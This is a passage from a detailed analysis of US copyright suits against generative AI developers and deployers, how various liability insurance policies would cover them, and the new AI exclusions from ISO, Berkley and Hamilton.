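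Chatbot developers can argue that their cases differ from this one. Ross's system produced no new text, its sources were fairly uncreative legal summaries, and it competed with Westlaw more directly than a chatbot competes with a novel, as Jahner noted before oral argument (*First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, 2026). The ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in New York and California, where copyright owners have brought most of the large cases. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

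The court's reasoning could still hurt developers. If training is just a step toward a competing product, a judge has to consider that product when deciding whether the training was fair use. News publishers want judges to do this, and the Justice Department argues against it in the New York Times case.

The music industry has settled some of its suits. Universal Music Group settled with the AI music company Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music Group settled with Udio and its competitor Suno the following month. The companies combined the settlements with licenses for future products and did not publish the amounts, so an insurer can't tell how much the AI companies paid for past infringement.

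Whether AI training is fair use was still unsettled on November 5, 2026, according to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that some training may be fair use and some may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026).

### What counts of AI lawsuits can show

Gallagher Re, the reinsurance arm of the broker Gallagher, worked with MIT and the insurance startup Testudo to count more than 700 US lawsuits over generative AI, 11.2 percent of them about copyright. The suits increased by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, Risk & Insurance reports. That figure is so large partly because there were few generative AI products to sue over in 2021. Growth in filings sped up from 59 percent in 2024 to 137 percent in 2025. The 137 percent figure comes from Testudo, which sells insurance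 against such suits, according to Insurance Insider US's *AI litigation up 137% in 2025*.

Other counts differ from Gallagher Re's because the firms define an AI lawsuit differently. The consulting firm J.S. Held (2026) had 426 AI cases in its database in July 2026, including 42 filed between April and June. That is far fewer than Gallagher Re's total, although the database runs later and isn't limited to the United States. Ocean Tomo, a J.S. Held company, estimated that 69 percent of AI suits have nothing to do with intellectual property, while about 77 percent of the suits in Gallagher Re's count fall outside copyright and patents. *AI's War in the Courtroom*, published by Best Law Firms, reports that the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton was tracking more than 50 pending federal suits by intellectual property owners against AI developers in late 2025.

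These counts are a poor guide to cost. The Anthropic case was one lawsuit over 482,460 books, and it counts the same as a photographer's suit over a single picture. If it is among the roughly 80 copyright suits in Gallagher Re's total, it makes up about 1 percent of them, yet it led to a $1.5 billion payment. A patent suit also counts as one, although patent law has no equivalent of statutory damages per work. Ross's case does too, even though the company had gone out of business before its appeal. The counts also leave out how many works are registered, how much the defense costs, and whether the defendant was insured.

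### Why insurers struggle to price the risk

An underwriter, who decides which risks an insurer accepts and at what price, usually starts from past losses. Car insurers can study millions of accidents, but for AI training there is one very large public settlement, Anthropic's, and it was about piracy. At the panel that The Royal Gazette covered, Scarratt, a Gallagher Re executive, asked whether insurers should estimate AI liability from past lawsuits or "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them". Testing might show how often a model reproduces protected text, but it wouldn't reveal where the developer got its training data, which was the issue in Anthropic's settlement.

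Insurers may already be paying AI claims that their premiums don't account for. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told the S&P Global reporter Hailey Ross (2026) that traditional underwriters were "silently covering a risk that they don't really understand". He sells a competing product, but others share his concern. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard AI exclusions, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse to cover the risk.

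Insurers could still cover a risk with an uncertain price by charging extra and capping what they pay. An insurer with a $10 million policy limit would lose $10 million on a $1.5 billion settlement, plus legal costs if those are on top of the limit. The bigger danger is having to pay the full limits on many policies at once, which insurers call correlated losses.

Imagine that an insurer sells a $10 million policy to each of 20 developers, and that each has a 5 percent chance of a full loss in a given year. On average, the insurer will pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of five or more in one year is less than 0.3 percent, so the insurer will rarely pay $50 million. If one court decision triggers all 20 losses or none, the average is still $10 million, but there is a 5 percent chance of paying $200 million. The second insurer needs far more capital to sell the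 same policies, and has to charge for it. (The numbers are invented, and real claims would fall somewhere between these extremes.)

Copyright claims against different AI developers are likely to be correlated, for several reasons. Developers often copied the same material, such as large public collections of web pages and, in some cases, pirate libraries. In December 2025, Carreyrou and five other writers sued six developers at once. Evidence from one case can also lead to another. An adult film company sued Meta over 2,396 movies in July 2025, apparently after learning about Meta's downloading from the case before Judge Chhabria, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Generative AI*.

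Above all, the suits share a legal question. OpenAI asked to combine 12 suits against it from California and New York, and a panel of federal judges sent them to Judge Stein for pretrial proceedings because they shared facts. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* describes how Ross's lawyers cited the Justice Department's position on AI and fair use to the Third Circuit. The law firm Sterne Kessler reports that the district court's 2025 ruling against Ross had by then influenced a case over an AI tool that generates study materials.

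A ruling that training isn't fair use would also apply to past copying, because courts apply their interpretation of a statute retroactively. An insurer could then face claims under policies it sold years earlier and can no longer reprice. A ruling for developers would help insurers just as widely, though claims over piracy and outputs might still proceed.

Gallagher Re has warned that a flaw in one popular model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. Insurers could reduce that exposure by covering customers of different models. Covering several developers protects an insurer much less against a copyright ruling that applies to all of them.

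## Which policies covered copyright claims before the AI exclusions?

Before insurers wrote AI exclusions, a company facing a copyright suit was most likely to be covered by a media liability, tech errors-and-omissions or specialist intellectual property policy. The commercial general liability (CGL) policy, which far more businesses carry, covered copyright infringement only in the policyholder's own advertisements. An AI exclusion on a CGL policy therefore removes very little cover for a developer sued over AI training, but rather more for a shop whose AI-written advertisement copies someone's work.

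### Copyright in the standard CGL form

Coverage B of the CGL form pays damages for "personal and advertising injury", but it doesn't cover everything that can go wrong in advertising. The form lists particular offenses, such as false arrest and defamation, and a claim has to fit one of them. The copyright offense is "infringing upon another's copyright, trade dress or slogan in your 'advertisement'", in the copy of the wording that appears in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *Boehm v. Scheels All Sports, Inc*. (Trade dress is the distinctive look of a product or its packaging.)

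An "advertisement" is a notice that the policyholder broadcasts or publishes about its goods, products or services to attract customers or supporters. Material on the internet counts, but on a website, only the part that promotes the business is an advertisement.

The form then excludes injury arising out of the infringement of copyrights, patents, trademarks, trade secrets and other intellectual property rights. It makes an exception for infringement of copyright, trade dress or slogan in the policyholder's advertisement, so the exclusion doesn't reduce coverage for the copyright offense. It mainly stops a policyholder from getting coverage for a wider infringement claim under a different offense, such as using someone else's advertising idea.

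Another exclusion applies to media and internet businesses, including companies whose business is advertising, broadcasting, publishing, designing websites for others, or providing internet search, access, content or services. It removes nearly all of their Coverage B, including cover for their own advertisements, and leaves cover only for a few offenses such as false arrest and wrongful eviction.

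Insurers had cut back general liability cover for copyright two decades before ChatGPT. Older endorsements applied to copyright infringement "in the course of" the policyholder's advertising activities and also listed "piracy" and "unfair competition", according to Weimer (2024) in *Colorado CGL Coverage B Demystified*. ISO brought advertising injury into its standard policy in 1986. By the 2001 edition, the policy contained both the intellectual property exclusion and the limit on websites, according to *Coverage for Copyright Infringement in the Marketing of Computer Software*, by the law firm Thompson Coe.

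ISO has since revised its general liability forms again, for policies written on or after October 1, 2026 in 48 jurisdictions. It has also issued an endorsement amending the definition of personal and advertising injury, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Circular Tracker* (2026). Newer policies may therefore be worded differently, but the older wording still governs advertisements that infringed in earlier years because CGL cover is on an occurrence basis.

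Some businesses had no cover for personal and advertising injury. Event USA, a sports memorabilia dealer in the *Boehm* case, had State Farm policies with an endorsement that removed this cover entirely. Its president said an insurance agent had assured him the policies would "cover all activities of our business". The court enforced the endorsement anyway because its wording was clear.

### A training claim under a CGL policy

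If a newspaper sues an AI developer for copying its articles to train a model, the developer has to show its general liability insurer that the newspaper alleges infringement in an advertisement. Training copies are stored in a dataset on the developer's servers and aren't published to attract customers, so a complaint about training alone doesn't allege that offense. Coverage A doesn't help either, because it covers damage to tangible property and a copyright isn't tangible.

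The closest precedent is probably *St. Paul Fire and Marine Insurance Company v. Giganews, Inc. et al*, a 2016 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas. Giganews sold access to files on Usenet, an old network of online discussion groups. Perfect 10, an adult entertainment company, accused Giganews and a related business of infringing more than 267,000 of its works. Their insurer, St. Paul, refused to defend them. St. Paul's policy wording differed from the ISO form but also covered copyright infringement only in the policyholder's advertising.

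Giganews pointed out that the policy defined advertising broadly, as attracting attention "by any means" to seek customers or increase sales. Judge Sam Sparks still ruled for St. Paul. Perfect 10 had alleged that customers saw its pictures after buying a subscription, logging in and searching for them. The pictures were part of the product, and Perfect 10 had made no allegations about the content of Giganews's advertisements. An AI developer would have the same difficulty, since an infringing chatbot answer usually reaches someone already using the service.

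The developer could argue instead that its marketing encouraged users to infringe. An internet company made a similar argument in *Hurricane Electric, LLC v. National Fire Insurance Company of Hartford*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Film owners had complained that "promotional language" on Hurricane's website induced its subscribers to pirate movies. The court held that coverage extended only to an advertisement that itself infringes, not to one that leads customers to a service that enables infringement.

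Hurricane also lost because its insurer had a duty to defend it only against a "suit". The demand letter Hurricane received wasn't a suit, and the mediation that followed didn't count because the insurer hadn't consented to it. A developer in the same position would have to pay its own lawyers during talks with publishers over past copying, even if its policy covered the eventual lawsuit.

A developer has a better argument for coverage if a real advertisement contains the plaintiff's work. If the developer's promotional video showed a chatbot reproducing three paragraphs of a newspaper article, the newspaper could allege infringement in an advertisement. In most states the insurer would then have to defend the whole suit, including the training claims. That defense could be worth more than the indemnity, because CGL insurers typically pay defense costs on top of the limit, according to Haynes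 Boone's *What Every Lawyer Should Know About Insurance Coverage for Intellectual Property Risk* (2026).

The complaint has to allege infringement in an advertisement, though. In *Boehm*, photographers said that two defendants had "copied, advertised, displayed, published, and sold" copies of photographs for Wisconsin sports teams. The judge found that this wasn't enough because the photographers hadn't alleged that the advertised photographs were infringing. Even that allegation wouldn't have been enough unless an infringing picture appeared in the advertisement itself.

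Even if an advertisement did infringe, the exclusion for media and internet businesses could still bar coverage. A company that sells answers over the internet looks much like an internet content or service provider, especially if its chatbot also searches the web. The developer could reply that it is a software company, and that courts should read an unclear exclusion in its favor. No court appears to have decided whether the exclusion applies to a language model's developer, and the *Hurricane* court didn't need to rule on it.

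Lawyers for policyholders argue the opposite about many other AI losses. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* argues that traditional policies may cover losses such as accidents involving autonomous vehicles, discrimination by hiring tools and privacy breaches. These examples are persuasive, but none is a copyright claim.

### An output claim over a deployer's advertisement

The result is different if a furniture shop uses an AI model to make a picture for its online catalogue, and the picture closely copies a photographer's work. The exception to the intellectual property exclusion applies because the alleged infringement is in an advertisement, the catalogue page. The shop also isn't in a media or internet business. Without an AI exclusion, the insurer would very likely owe the shop a defense.

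A product listing can count as an advertisement. One of the insurers in *Boehm* argued that an Amazon listing was like an item on a shop shelf, but the judge disagreed because a seller publishes the listing to attract buyers. Promoting a business online also doesn't necessarily make it a publisher, as the law firm Hunton points out in *Business Liability Policy Requires Insurer to Defend Defamation*. An advertising agency that made the same picture for the shop would have more trouble getting coverage, since advertising is its business.

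Nothing in this wording depends on how the shop made the picture. According to Taft's *AI Risks*, a CGL policy could cover a claim that generative AI output inadvertently infringed a copyright. (Insurers have other exclusions for policyholders that knew they were violating someone's rights.)

The policy covers infringement only in advertising. If the shop also sells cushions printed with the picture, the cushions infringe too, but they aren't covered because they are products. If the shop were sued over both, the insurer would probably have to defend the whole suit, but it would owe only the part of a judgment that came from the catalogue.

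A claim can also fail because the standard form excludes material that the policyholder first published before the policy period began. In *Boehm*, a dealer had posted his Amazon listings in 2011 and 2012, but his policy with Society Insurance started in January 2015. The judge found that the listings could count as advertisements but still ruled for the insurer. A dealer in that position would have to seek coverage under an older policy, if he had one.

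### Media liability

Publishers and broadcasters buy media liability cover because the CGL form excludes most of what they do. A media policy covers infringing content whether or not it advertises anything, so without an AI exclusion it would normally cover an AI-written article, unless it limited cover to content made in other ways. Insurance Business' *Generative AI presents E&O risks for media and entertainment firms* nevertheless reports industry uncertainty about whether insurers will pay claims for AI-made content.

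St. Paul refused to defend Giganews under its CGL policy, but two other insurers defended it in the same case under media policies. Travelers Lloyds, which belonged to the same corporate group as St. Paul, used a communications and media form, and AIG used an internet media form.

The two policies were far too small. The Travelers Lloyds policy had a limit of $1 million, and Giganews and its co-defendant had exhausted both policies, spending about $8 million on the case. By then they had won summary judgment on the copyright claims. An underwriter warns in IA Magazine's *How AI is Changing the Need for Media Liability Coverage* that a company can be right about copyright and still need insurance.

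Training claims fit media policies less well. These policies often cover wrongs committed while gathering content as well as while publishing it, so a developer could argue that it gathered articles much as a research department does. The insurer could answer that the developer gathered them to build software rather than to publish anything. Giganews's media insurers defended it against claims of large-scale copying, but Perfect 10 accused Giganews of displaying the pictures to customers, which is closer to publishing than training is.

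Media policies can also exclude claims that arise from a contract, which matters when the policyholder had a license and exceeded it. According to LexBlog, the educational publisher McGraw-Hill sued its insurer, Illinois National, over the defense of copyright claims from photographers whose pictures it had licensed. A New York appeals court rejected the insurer's reliance on its contract exclusions because the photographers could have sued for infringement with or without a license, so the license wasn't the "but for" cause of the loss. An insurer could cite similar exclusions against OpenAI, which reportedly received 1.8 million New York Times articles under a license that restricted their use. The McGraw-Hill ruling could help OpenAI, depending on the wording of its policies and which state's law applied.

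### Tech errors-and-omissions

A software company can seldom use Coverage B when someone accuses its product of copying, so it relies mainly on tech errors-and-omissions cover. Insurers write much of the wording in these policies themselves, and it varies more than CGL wording. Whether a policy covers copyright claims often depends on both the base form and its endorsements. Covington's *Generative AI Loss Adds New Risk Area to Insurance Policies* (2023) gives the example of Philadelphia Insurance, whose tech form excludes some copyright claims while an optional media endorsement covers copyright infringement and plagiarism.

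A dispute over a similar policy reached the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of Wisconsin in *CivilGEO, Inc. v. Hiscox Insurance Company, Inc.* (2026). Eternix, a competitor, alleged that CivilGEO, which sells engineering software, had obtained a trial version of Eternix's program and put the code into its own products. The base form of CivilGEO's policy excluded copyright claims. A technology endorsement restored that coverage, but only up to a sublimit of $200,000 within the policy's larger overall limit.

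Hiscox first told CivilGEO that the policy might cover a copyright claim, then refused to pay anything. It argued that the policy covered mistakes in services performed for others, whereas Eternix's suit was about a product. Judge Catherine Furay found the phrase "performed for others for compensation" ambiguous and read it in CivilGEO's favor. The policy's definition of technology services included software development, and customers paid for the result. Because the policy potentially covered the copyright claim, Hiscox had to defend the whole suit, including trade secret claims that the policy excluded.

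By then CivilGEO had filed for bankruptcy, which it blamed partly on Hiscox's refusal. It had spent about $1.35 million on lawyers and experts, nearly seven times the $200,000 sublimit. Furay awarded CivilGEO the sublimit plus interest, provided its costs proved to exceed that amount, and left the calculation of any further sum to later proceedings. Under Wisconsin law, an insurer that breaches its duty to defend is responsible for all the defense costs, while one that honors the duty has a much better case for paying only the sublimit.

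The decision gives AI developers a reasonable argument that tech errors-and-omissions policies cover training claims. A developer also copies material while building software, and customers pay to use what it builds. An insurer could argue that the case is different because Eternix said its code was inside the product, whereas AI developers generally say a trained model does not contain the articles used to train it. The ruling is also unpublished, applies one state's law and decides only whether the insurer had a duty to defend.

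Winning that argument may be worth little to a developer whose policy has a small sublimit. At the statutory minimum of $750 per work, $200,000 covers 266 works and leaves almost nothing for legal fees. Coverage also depends on the policy's retroactive date. CivilGEO's was in April 2011, early enough for the conduct at issue, but a developer that first bought cover after assembling its training data may have none for the original copying.

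Ordinary professional liability policies, which companies outside the technology industry buy, sometimes contain no intellectual property exclusion. *Insurer Must Defend Real Estate Firm Against Copyright Suit* (Patti, 2026) reports that a Massachusetts federal court ruled in February 2026 that an insurer must defend a real estate firm against an architect's copyright suit over marketing materials for a new house. The policy excluded "theft", "misappropriation" and "improper use" of funds, account information or other property, but the court held that this didn't bar cover for the copyright claim. Describing AI training as theft, as Hecht did at Microsoft, wouldn't necessarily bring a copyright suit within such an exclusion.

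### Standalone intellectual property cover

Some insurers sell policies written specifically for infringement suits. A defensive policy of this kind pays for the policyholder's defense and damages without requiring the copying to count as advertising, publishing or a technology service. It can cover a claim over AI training or output if it includes copyright and the insurer has agreed to cover the particular activity. Many buyers are mainly worried about patents, so a policy won't necessarily meet both conditions.

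Haynes Boone lists two optional features useful to AI developers. A policy may cover contractual indemnity claims from licensees, which could help a developer that has promised to protect its customers from copyright suits. Some policies also pay for lost profits or the cost of withdrawing a product after an infringement case. This coverage could include part of the cost of withdrawing a model, but probably not the cost of training a new one.

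### Cyber and directors-and-officers policies

Cyber insurance usually covers security incidents and breaches of personal data, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Copyright infringement is neither, whether it happens in training or in a chatbot's answer. But many cyber policies also include a media liability section, which K&L Gates' *Navigating the New Frontier* (2024) says typically covers defense costs and damages for copyright infringement.

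Most cyber policies also have some form of intellectual property exclusion, according to Haynes Boone. Some exclude only patents, trade secrets and copyright in software, so they could still cover a claim over a photograph on the policyholder's website. But a media section that covers the website would be poorly suited to a claim over AI training.

A cyber endorsement doesn't necessarily replace general liability cover. Law360's *Cyber Ruling Illustrates Risks Of Overlapping Coverages* (2025) describes a Minnesota case in which an insurer argued that general liability cover didn't apply to a lawsuit because it involved a "multimedia peril" under a cyber endorsement. The court rejected the argument. A deployer with an infringing advertisement may likewise be able to seek cover under both.

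Directors-and-officers insurance is less likely to cover a copyright claim. A public company's policy usually covers the company itself only for securities claims, so it doesn't cover an ordinary copyright suit. Private companies often have broader cover, but with an intellectual property exclusion. Soon after the New York Times sued OpenAI, Sarah Abrams, who heads professional liability claims at the insurer Bowhead Specialty, asked whether an exclusion for the "theft" of intellectual property could apply if AI training was fair use. She noted that no court had yet ruled on such a case.

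That argument probably fails where the exclusion covers "actual or alleged" infringement, as many do. The newspaper's allegation is enough to remove defense coverage, and if a court later finds that training was fair use, the company owes no damages for the insurer to pay. A shareholder suit accusing directors of hiding the copyright risk is a different claim, and coverage for it depends on how broadly the insurer wrote the exclusion.

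### Umbrella and excess policies

Large companies buy their liability limits in layers. An excess policy adds to the limit of the policy beneath it. An umbrella policy may also cover some claims that the lower policy doesn't, but these rarely include copyright claims. Giganews had $5 million of umbrella cover from St. Paul above a $2 million general liability limit, but it got no defense under either policy. State Farm's umbrella policy for Event USA had almost the same advertising injury endorsement as the primary policy.

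Buying more excess cover above a CGL policy therefore does little for a developer facing a training claim. Excess cover above a media or tech policy is much more useful if it follows that policy's terms. It can still leave a gap if the underlying policy has a copyright sublimit, because the excess insurer may refuse to cover claims subject to one.

The table compares typical policies with no AI exclusion. Here, "training claim" means a claim against a developer, and "output claim" means a claim against a deployer.

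| Policy | Training claim | Output claim |
|---|---|---|
| CGL | Doubtful, because the copying isn't in an advertisement. The media and internet exclusion may also apply. | Likely if the infringement is in the deployer's own advertisement and it isn't a media or internet business. |
| Media liability | Arguable if the policy covers gathering content as well as publishing it. | Usually yes, for content within the deployer's described media activities. |
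| Tech errors-and-omissions | Possible if the policy covers copyright and counts training as part of a technology service. A small sublimit may apply. | Possible if the content was part of a technology product or service for customers. A small sublimit may apply. |
| Standalone intellectual property | Possible if the policy includes copyright and the insurer accepted the training activity. | Possible if the policy includes copyright and the insurer accepted the use of AI content. |
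| Cyber | Usually no. | Sometimes, through a media liability part. |
| Directors-and-officers | Usually no. | Usually no. |
| Umbrella or excess | Usually the same as the policy beneath. | Usually the same as the policy beneath. |

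## What do the new AI exclusions remove, and will courts enforce them?

An AI exclusion on a commercial general liability (CGL) policy can leave a deployer uninsured when its AI-made advertisement copies someone's work. It removes little coverage for a developer sued over training, because the policy probably never covered that claim. Developers have more to lose from exclusions on errors-and-omissions policies, and at least one insurer's exclusion expressly applies to AI development. No court appears to have ruled on an AI exclusion as of early December 2026, so predictions about enforcement rest on older cases about similar wording.

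### The three ISO endorsements

PropertyCasualty360 has printed the text of the three optional endorsements that ISO introduced in January 2026. All three exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, but they change different parts of a company's insurance.

| Form | Cover it removes | Effect on copyright claims |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Coverage A (bodily injury and property damage) and Coverage B (personal and advertising injury) | Removes cover for AI-related infringement in advertisements |
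| CG 40 48 | Coverage B only | The same |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate products and completed operations cover | None |

Products and completed operations cover is for harm caused by a company's goods after it sells them, or by its work after it finishes. If a customer followed an AI-written manual, wired a heater wrongly and burned down the house, CG 35 08 could remove the manufacturer's cover. CG 35 08 doesn't affect copyright claims. An insurer willing to cover accidents like that fire, but not AI-made advertisements, can attach CG 40 48 to a CGL policy, which leaves Coverage A unchanged.

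CG 40 48 fits on one page. Apart from its headings, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025) has one sentence that removes cover and one that defines generative AI. The definition is "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and has "the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video or code. Verisk based it on government definitions and those of the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. (The Big "I" is a trade association for independent insurance agents.)

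The word "responses" makes the definition wider than it first appears. Lyons gives the example of an AI vision system that inspects goods on a production line and passes a whole defective batch. An insurer could argue that "pass" is a response, though few engineers would call the system generative, since it sorts images rather than making them. The manufacturer could answer that each of ISO's examples is a type of content, and that the insurer's reading would leave the word "generative" with no meaning.

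ISO's clause excludes injury arising out of generative AI, without mentioning anyone's use or development of it. ISO's assault and battery exclusion, from the same batch of forms, applies to "actual, alleged or threatened" acts "committed by anyone". The AI exclusion contains neither phrase. An insurer can argue that the shorter wording is broader because it doesn't limit the exclusion to the policyholder's own use of AI, while a policyholder can argue that ISO knew how to exclude mere allegations and chose not to.

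### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

WR Berkley introduced its exclusion in 2025 for directors-and-officers, errors-and-omissions and fiduciary liability policies. (Fiduciary liability covers the people who run employee benefit plans.) The full text appears in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, an analysis by lawyers at Hunton. It bars payment for any claim "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" any of these:

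- the actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI, by anyone
- the policyholder's statements about AI, including its plans for AI and its assessment of the threats from AI
- alleged violations of laws that regulate AI or disclosures about AI
- demands or legal requirements that the company investigate or respond to the risks of AI

The item on use and development matters most for copyright. "Development" describes training much more directly than anything in the ISO forms. Berkley's examples include any content created or distributed using AI, any product or service containing AI that the policyholder sells or uses, and the policyholder's failure to detect that someone else used AI. Under the last example, if a marketing agency buys an illustration from a freelancer who secretly used an image generator, the agency can lose its errors-and-omissions cover for the resulting copyright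 suit.

The item on statements affects directors. If shareholders sue an AI developer's board for hiding the risk of copyright suits, the insurer can argue that the claim arises out of the company's disclosures about AI. The exclusion also extends to assessments of threats from competitors, so it could hurt even a newspaper company that uses no AI. Its shareholders might claim that the directors had played down how many readers they were losing to chatbots.

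Berkley defines AI as any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", which can be predictions, recommendations or decisions as well as content. This part of the definition closely follows one that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2023 for AI policy. It covers spam filters and banks' fraud detectors. It also easily covers Lyons's vision system, with no argument over the word "responses".

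Hunton's lawyers argue that the definition invites disputes because the brokers, risk managers, claims handlers and judges who have to apply it aren't engineers. That seems a weak objection, since judges often decide technical questions with the help of experts. Its breadth is a bigger problem for Berkley. Read literally, the definition could include automated tools that companies used for years before ChatGPT, as Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* points out. The blog, written by lawyers who represent policyholders, puts "absolute" in quotation marks when describing the exclusions because its writers expect courts to find limits.

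### Hamilton's and other insurers' wordings

Hamilton Insurance Group has used an exclusion with a narrower definition of AI, but it requires a looser connection between the AI and the claim. It applies to claims that arise out of generative AI and to those "in any way involving" its use. Hamilton defines generative AI as systems that produce text, imagery, audio or synthetic data in response to a user's prompts, and it gives ChatGPT, Bard, Midjourney and DALL-E as examples. The list is already dated, since Google renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024, but it isn't exhaustive. A spam filter is outside this definition because users don't prompt it.

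*The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, by Fehling, Levine and Bundschuh, quotes an exclusion for professional liability policies from another, unnamed insurer. It bars coverage for claims "related to, in whole, or in part, any use of artificial intelligence", including use by employees, contractors and people with no connection to the policy. The clause doesn't require the AI to have made the final decision, so an insurer could apply it even when a person made that decision.

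The sentence that introduces this exclusion provides only that the insurer "will not defend" such claims, and doesn't mention paying a judgment or settlement. A policyholder could argue that the exclusion removes the insurer's duty to defend but not its duty to indemnify. The insurer surely didn't intend that, but courts read unclear wording against the company that wrote it.

Some insurers write definitions that list large language models, image generators and autonomous agents, while many of the other filings follow ISO's definition, according to Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. The article reports on a webinar by Insuraviews, which tracks the forms insurers file with state regulators. The presenters noticed that the definitions don't distinguish a company's own AI from a service it buys.

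Some restrictions on AI cover aren't labeled "AI exclusion." Fenwick describes insurers that carve out liability for AI outputs or third-party AI tools by changing a policy's definitions or base form. Such a carve-out can remove as much copyright cover as an endorsement. It may also be easier to enforce, because it leaves the burden of proof with the policyholder.

### How far "arising out of" reaches

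All of these exclusions except the quieter carve-outs depend on a connection between AI and the claim. In insurance law, "arising out of" usually requires less than its everyday sense of "caused by". Courts tend to look for some causal connection rather than direct causation, according to Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*. Crawford, who represents policyholders, concedes that even a claim tangentially related to generative AI could fall within the ISO forms. Shumaker adds that an insurer doesn't have to show that AI was the only cause.

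The California Court of Appeal applied this phrase in *Practice Fusion, Inc. v. Freedom Specialty Insurance Company* (2024). Practice Fusion, a software company, had designed and coded alerts under contracts with pharmaceutical companies. Its directors-and-officers policies excluded claims "alleging, arising out of, based upon or attributable to" professional services for others. The court held that the exclusion barred coverage for the company's $118 million settlement with the Justice Department, according to The D&O Diary's *Professional Services Exclusion Bars D&O Coverage for $118 Million DOJ Settlement* (2024).

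The policies didn't define "professional services", but the court read "arising out of" broadly, as the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary explains. It also rejected Practice Fusion's argument that it had supplied a product, not a service. The opinion is unpublished, so litigants in California generally can't cite it as precedent, but it shows how readily a court may apply the phrase to software work when that work is the alleged wrong.

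Sixteen years earlier, the California Court of Appeal sided with a policyholder in *Food Pro International, Inc. v. Farmers Insurance Exchange* (2008). A construction worker injured in a fall had sued a consulting firm, and the firm's CGL insurer relied on an exclusion for professional services. The court held that the suit was potentially outside the exclusion, even though professional services were the firm's business. An exclusion therefore doesn't necessarily apply just because the excluded activity was in the background of an accident.

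New York courts often apply a stricter test, under which an exclusion applies only if the claim wouldn't exist "but for" the excluded thing. The insurer's contract exclusions failed this test in the McGraw-Hill case over licensed photographs. Two companies with identical AI exclusions could therefore get different results if different states' laws govern their policies.

### Three claims to test the wording

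The table compares how the three insurers' wordings would probably apply to one suit over training and two over brochures. It assumes that the policy would have covered each claim without the exclusion, which is generous for the training suit. The answers are predictions, since no court has ruled on these questions.

| Claim | ISO | Berkley | Hamilton |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newspaper sues a developer for copying articles to train a model | Probably excluded, with room for argument | Excluded | Unclear if the suit is only about training |
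| A photographer sues a shop over a brochure picture made by an image generator | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| A competitor sues a shop over brochure text that an employee copied and a chatbot proofread | Probably covered | Probably covered | Excluded if read literally |

#### The training suit

Under ISO's wording, a developer can argue that it copied the articles before the model existed, so the copying can't have arisen out of the model. The developer might add, as McGraw-Hill did about its licenses, that a newspaper can sue over unauthorized copies whatever the copies were for.

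The insurer would answer that the developer made the copies only to build a generative model. In a state that requires only a loose causal connection, the insurer probably has the better argument. The result is harder to predict in New York. The copyright claim doesn't legally depend on AI, but the copying wouldn't have happened without the plan to build the model.

This dispute matters little under a CGL policy, which covers infringement only in the policyholder's own advertisements. It would matter a lot if an insurer copied ISO's sentence into a tech errors-and-omissions policy, under which a developer has a reasonable claim to coverage.

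Berkley's exclusion defeats the argument from timing because it includes the word "development". A developer might still argue that some copying was separate from development, much as Judge Alsup separated Anthropic's pirated library from its training. An insurer could reply that an AI company collects millions of books mainly to help it develop AI. The insurer would probably win under wording as broad as "attributable to", but the developer's argument is at least plausible under ISO's wording.

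Hamilton's exclusion depends on the "use" of a system that answers prompts, and training happens before a model can do that. A suit that concerned only training might therefore fall outside the exclusion. But many plaintiffs, including the New York Times, also sue over what the model later produced, and those suits plainly involve its use.

#### The image generator

This is the easiest case for insurers. The shop typed a prompt and published the result. The infringing picture would not have existed without the generator, so the case satisfies even a "but for" test.

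Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* warns that using another company's AI tool may not avoid an exclusion, and that even incidental use may trigger one. The insurer has a weaker argument for applying the exclusion if AI made only part of the picture. Suppose a designer copied the photograph by hand and used a generator to extend the sky around it. The photographer's complaint would be about the copied photograph, since the added sky didn't infringe anything.

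The shop may also get a defense for a while if the complaint doesn't mention AI. The photographer doesn't know how the shop made the picture, so she might allege only copying. In states where a judge compares only the complaint with the policy, the insurer would have to start paying for a defense because nothing in the complaint would show that the exclusion applies. Evidence about the generator could still end the insurer's obligation to pay a judgment. Other states let insurers rely on outside facts from the beginning.

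A photographer might also wrongly allege that the shop's hand-drawn picture came from an AI generator. Berkley's exclusion covers "alleged" use of AI, so even a mistaken accusation could remove cover. ISO's exclusion omits that word, so the shop could argue that no injury arose out of AI.

#### The proofread brochure

The third shop's employee copied three paragraphs from a competitor and asked a chatbot to correct the spelling. The shop would have infringed in the same way without the chatbot. The infringement doesn't have even a loose causal connection to the chatbot, so the ISO and Berkley exclusions probably don't apply.

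Neither Hamilton's phrase "in any way involving" nor the unnamed insurer's "in whole, or in part" clearly requires causation. Fehling and colleagues warn that insurers could use wording like this even where AI played a negligible role. A court might well reject that reading, but the shop would have to pay lawyers to contest it.

Crawford's example of an email program is a harder case for the policyholder than the brochure. The program's AI suggests a reply with a crucial typo, and the user sends it without checking. The AI introduces that error, whereas a person made the mistake in the brochure and the AI failed to catch it. If the employee had asked the chatbot whether the text was safe to publish, and it had wrongly answered yes, the insurer would have a stronger argument that the infringement arose partly out of AI.

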